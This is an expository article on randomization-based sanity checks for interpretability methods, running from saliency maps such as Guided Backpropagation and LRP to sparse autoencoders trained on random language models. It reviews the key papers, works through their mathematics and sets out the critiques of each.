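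For example, a filter with three weights on a one-dimensional strip of pixels could give the response $2x_{i+1} + x_i - 2x_{i-1}$ at position $i$. The derivative for pixel $i$ is then $2a_{i-1} + a_i - 2a_{i+1}$. The table shows six pixels across a drop and a rise in brightness, with the strip continuing unchanged on both sides.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, bright to dark | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
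| Responses | 5 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient map | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Pixels, dark to bright | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Responses | 1 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, the map is flat in both uniform areas and jumps at the edge. In the second, the edge is just as sharp but does not appear in the map, because every response stays positive. Adebayo and colleagues write that it is "now clear why edges will be visible", but the derivation shows only that they can be. A reviewer of the paper had called the analysis "hand wavy" for this reason. With many different filters, some would reveal each edge. Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" a similar principle holds for deeper networks.

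Edges in this map may not be a fault, either. The plain gradient gives this small network's exact sensitivity to each pixel. The reviewer who objected to the role of zero pointed out that a one-layer convolutional network is itself a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a correct explanation of it may well show edges.

The same difficulty affects the paper's best-known illustration. Adebayo and colleagues set saliency maps of three photographs beside the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sudden changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Some of the maps closely resemble that output, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. When the researchers blacked out everything but the edges in a photograph, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before. Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation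 bias, because viewers expect a good explanation to include an outline of the object.

All three reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues had reservations about the argument that saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector. One found the resemblance only partial and thought the differences might reflect the network. Another was not surprised by it, because neural networks process edges too, and asked for a simple correlation instead of a visual comparison. The published paper's appendix reports SSIM and HOG scores for this comparison. But a high score would not show that a method ignores the network, since a faithful map of a network that relies on outlines would also resemble an edge detector's output. That evidence has to come from randomization or theory. The comparison does show that a plausible outline is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

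### Why Guided Backpropagation reproduces the image

For Guided Backpropagation, such a theory already existed. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple random network the method approximately returns the input image. Their network has one convolutional layer with $N$ random filters $w^{(i)}$, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer with random weights $V$. All the weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. For each patch $y$ of the image, Guided Backpropagation adds up

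$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i,0)\;\mathbf{1}[w^{(i)}\!\cdot y>0]\;w^{(i)}$$

The condition $w^{(i)}\cdot y > 0$ comes from the ordinary ReLU. It keeps only the filters that point to the same side as the patch, which is about half of them. Their components in all other directions cancel out on average, so the mean of the surviving filters points along $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

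The factor $\max(V_i,0)$ comes from Guided Backpropagation's additional rule, which blocks negative signals. It is never negative and also averages $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. With many filters, the sum is therefore close to a positive multiple of the patch, and reassembling the patches gives the image. The result does not depend on the class, because every class has weights with the same average. The recovery is not exact even with unlimited filters, because each patch returns with the same overall strength whether it was faint or strong.

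The plain gradient has $V_i$ in place of $\max(V_i,0)$. Positive and negative values of $V_i$ are equally likely, so the contributions cancel and only random noise remains. The two methods differ on a random network because one of them sets negative values to zero in the backward pass.

Small filters also matter, because the number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each. For 3-by-3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that number to be at most on the order of a thousand. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a readable picture of a cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller version of the image, a fully connected network did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters. This is close to the direct test of architecture that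 the workshop paper lacked. It supports the conjecture that convolutional structure makes the image appear in the map, but only for methods that also block negative signals, since the gradient produced noise in both networks.

Training only partly changes this behavior. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out. Nie and colleagues argue that Guided Backpropagation then recovers a filtered version of the image, which still hardly depends on the class. They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that a trained VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

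They also mixed trained and random layers in VGG-16, months before the NeurIPS paper appeared. When the convolutional layers were trained, the Guided Backpropagation map was almost the same whether the fully connected layers above them were trained or random. But randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, and networks with more trained convolutional layers removed more of the background. Adebayo and colleagues' correction later reached the same results.

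## Later criticism, repairs and uses of the randomization test

Whether Guided Backpropagation fails the randomization test depends partly on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture from MNIST or ImageNet usually shows a single centred object, which determines the label. A correct map for a trained network highlights that object. A random network may respond to the same object because the picture contains little else. The two maps then look alike even if the method describes both networks faithfully.

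Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a correct map has to leave out part of what the image shows. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99 per cent accuracy. They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. When a pair included an espresso from the relevant group, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random network, so both methods passed.

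They call the task a confounder, because it determines both the images and what the trained network learns. To correct for it, they average the difference between the two maps over several tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one. An ordinary MNIST digit can belong to the usual recognition task or to a task of detecting whether the lower half of a digit is missing. Guided Backpropagation maps of the same digit looked much like a random network's in the recognition task, but clearly different in the other. Adebayo and colleagues held the image fixed and replaced the weights, so "confounder" is a debatable word here. Still, a method that seems insensitive on one task may respond clearly on another.

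Yona and Greenfeld based their conclusions on a few example maps, which they judged by eye. They also compared trained networks with entirely random ones, so their results do not contradict the finding that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the upper layers. If the lower layers learn to filter out the irrelevant object during training, it can disappear from the map whatever the upper layers do.

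The type of data also matters. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that leaving out the multiplication by the input nearly halved the SSIM of Integrated Gradients maps for photographs. In a text classifier, the maps changed at once with or without the multiplication.

### Why the least similar maps are not always the best

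Several later papers used the test to rank methods, assuming that the best method is the one whose maps change most. Binder, Weber and colleagues argued against ranking methods this way in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), presented at the CVPR conference in 2023. They compared the test with occlusion, an older check of whether altering the regions a map ranks highest lowers the class score. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, which removed texture but kept the colours.

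Guided Backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) did badly on the randomization test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the occlusion test. LRP divides the output score among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels.

Binder and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to noise. SSIM multiplies a comparison of average brightness by a second factor. For a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, this factor is

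$$\frac{C+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{C+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the expected covariance is zero and the factor shrinks to $C/(C+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B))$. With variances of 0.05 and the usual constant of 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1, that is less than 0.01. A "method" that ignored the network and drew a new random picture each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Spearman correlation has the same weakness.

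The gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may help gradient-based methods pass the randomization test. Computing the gradient twice for the same network gives the same map, so a change in the map still comes from a change in the weights. But if a small change in the weights scrambles the map, low similarity between maps is a poor measure of how much the network has changed.

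### What survives randomization from the top

The other part of the argument is that the cascade leaves the lower layers intact until late. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random. A faithful map should therefore give the grass a low score in both cases. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, randomized the rest and computed LRP maps. The outline of a fish and the details of a hat stayed visible, while grass and the surface of a lake still scored low.

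They also proved that strong activations tend to remain influential. Suppose that a unit receives input from $n_L$ strong activations and $n_S$ weak ones, and that every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. The new weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, so each group's total contribution is also normally distributed, and the ratio of the two totals follows a Cauchy distribution. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group matches or exceeds it is at most

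$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3.2 per cent. It rises to 25 per cent if there are 100 times as many weak activations as strong ones. So the regions that most strongly activated the lower layers will usually still dominate after the layers above are randomized, unless the weak regions greatly outnumber them.

The theorem covers a single unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on example maps to extend it to a whole network. The theorem also does not guarantee that signs are preserved, because a random weight is as likely to be negative as positive. A faithful signed map could change a lot while its absolute version stayed similar, which is consistent with Sundararajan and Taly's objection to absolute values.

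Skip connections preserve even more. They copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, so part of the signal never meets the randomized weights. Near such a layer, one can approximate the network as

$$f(x;\theta) \approx A(x;\theta)+B(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the randomized weights and $B$ does not depend on them. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with their original values. The LRP map barely changed, and it arguably should not have, since the network's answers had not changed much. This example applies best to independent randomization. In a cascade, the output layer is random from the first step, which scrambles the logits.

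These arguments explain why a faithful map may change only partly when some of the network is random, but they don't justify a map that still resembles the image when every layer is random. This happens with Guided Backpropagation, and Nie and colleagues' proof covers that case.

Five of the six researchers on Binder and colleagues' team had helped develop LRP, a method that the randomization test ranks low. Anyone can check their mathematics, but their choice of occlusion as the rival standard deserves more scrutiny. They admit that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that its results depend on how the images are altered, but say that it at least tests the trained network that people will use. They also accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the randomization test as a yes-or-no check and not ranking the methods that pass it.

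### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on Binder and colleagues' paper, tried to remove these faults in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first version of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT), Smooth MPRT, reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. It does this for both the trained and the randomized network, then computes the SSIM of the two averages. It also randomizes the layers from the input upwards, so that intact lower layers cannot preserve the picture.

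Averaging made the gradient-based maps noticeably more similar to each other and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. This supports the claim that noise had made the gradient look better on the test. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. By this measure, the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. The repaired test is also meant to evaluate the gradient, but with averaging it in effect evaluates SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noise is arguably a property of the method, and that users will see the noisy map.

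The second version, Efficient MPRT, does without pairwise comparison. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, takes the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin, and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread out. The result is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map $e$ to the map $\hat e$ of a fully random network:

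$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Suppose 85 per cent of the pixels fall into one of four bins and 5 per cent into each of the others. The entropy is then 0.59. If randomization changes the shares to 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the entropy rises to 1.28, and $q$ is about 1.18. The idea is that a network without knowledge should produce a less orderly explanation. However, the entropy does not depend on where the pixels are. If randomization moved every highlight from the bird to the sky without changing the distribution of scores, $q$ would be zero.

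Hedström and colleagues applied Efficient MPRT to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method ranked first on all four combinations. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. In some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below a map of pure noise, though by small margins. The maps from all ten methods changed to some extent when the network was randomized, so all ten passed the yes-or-no check.

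They also measured the tests' reliability, meaning whether results stay stable under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. The original test did not have the best average score in any of the 16 settings. The two new versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and many of the differences from the original were small. The repairs seem to help a little but do not make the test a dependable way to rank methods.

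Both versions are now part of Quantus, a software library of dozens of measures of explanation quality, from which developers of new methods can choose. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) uses Quantus to evaluate saliency methods that split a network into two parts with only non-negative weights. Its main comparison on VGG-16 covers occlusion, localization and stability. Guided Backpropagation, computed at a hidden layer selected for good results, beats Integrated Gradients on all six measures. But a random map also beats Integrated Gradients on one of them, selectivity, which tracks how fast the class score falls as the highest-ranked regions are removed. Noise can also score well on occlusion measures, so their disagreement with the randomization test does not show which is right.

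### From saliency maps to language models

Researchers have since applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents a token as a long list of numbers $x$. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

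$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W^{\text{dec}}z+b^{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat x$ resemble $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry, or latent, ideally responds to one recognizable concept, such as legal language. There may be hundreds of thousands of latents, so researchers often use another language model to describe each one from examples of text that activate it. They then score the description by how well a model can use it to identify the tokens that activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

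Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether such scores reveal that the underlying model has learned anything. They worked with Pythia, a family of language models built on the transformer, the standard design. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on five versions of the model:

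| Version | Weights | Vectors that represent the input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random values from before training | Random values from before training |
| Re-randomized with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, matched in the same way |
| Re-randomized without embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Learned |
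| Control | Learned | New noise each time a token occurs |

The autoencoders had 64 latents for every number in $x$, but only 32 latents in total could be active at once. Heap and colleagues trained them on 100 million tokens and scored 100 latents from each. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed $x$ were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

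The control helps explain why. In a random model, the word "vegetables" still enters as the same vector each time, so a latent can learn to recognize it. One latent in a late layer of a re-randomized model did this, and its description scored 0.96. The descriptions of two latents sampled from the last tested layer of the trained model scored only 0.71 and 0.63, perhaps because those latents responded to more varied text. A high score also does not guarantee a correct description. Another latent in a random model responded to the letters "cou", as in "couple" and "découvrir", but its automatic description, "polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.95.

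Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve structure already present in text. If the input is a sparse mixture of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the features' directions but keeps the same few features active. This resembles the argument that random convolutional layers preserve the edges of an image. Random layers may also create sparsity. In experiments with a small random network, the outputs looked fairly sparse even when the inputs were noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

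The metrics did separate trained from random versions of the smallest Pythia models, with the random ones scoring lower, and earlier work by other researchers had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess. Heap and colleagues also found that the entropy of the tokens that activate a latent separates the versions better. This entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as latents began to respond to varied words with a common meaning, but stayed low in the random ones because most latents still responded to one or a few tokens.

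The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The version for ICLR 2026 has a new title and emphasizes the metrics' shortcomings instead. The new title still makes a broader claim than the abstract, which reports similar scores "in many settings". Heap and colleagues state that autoencoders may capture more from a trained model than from a random one.

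Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomize something else. They leave the language model fully trained and fix part of the autoencoder at random values. In one variant the dictionary directions $W^{\text{dec}}$ are random and never change. In another, the encoder weights are random, so chance largely decides which text activates each latent. A third lets the dictionary directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points is at least 0.8. They trained these variants on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with ordinary autoencoders:

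| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from single latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact in the model without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random autoencoders were nearly as good, so good scores on these measures are little evidence that the dictionary contains the model's real features. But the comparison is weaker than it seems, because the rest of each autoencoder still learns from a trained model, and the limit of 0.8 allows up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length to be learned.

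An experiment with artificial data shows more directly that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well without finding most of the underlying features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on activations generated from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

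In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues argue more generally for controls of this kind. The title refers to a brain-imaging demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and the usual statistical methods of the time found apparent brain activity. Méloux and colleagues argue that saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.
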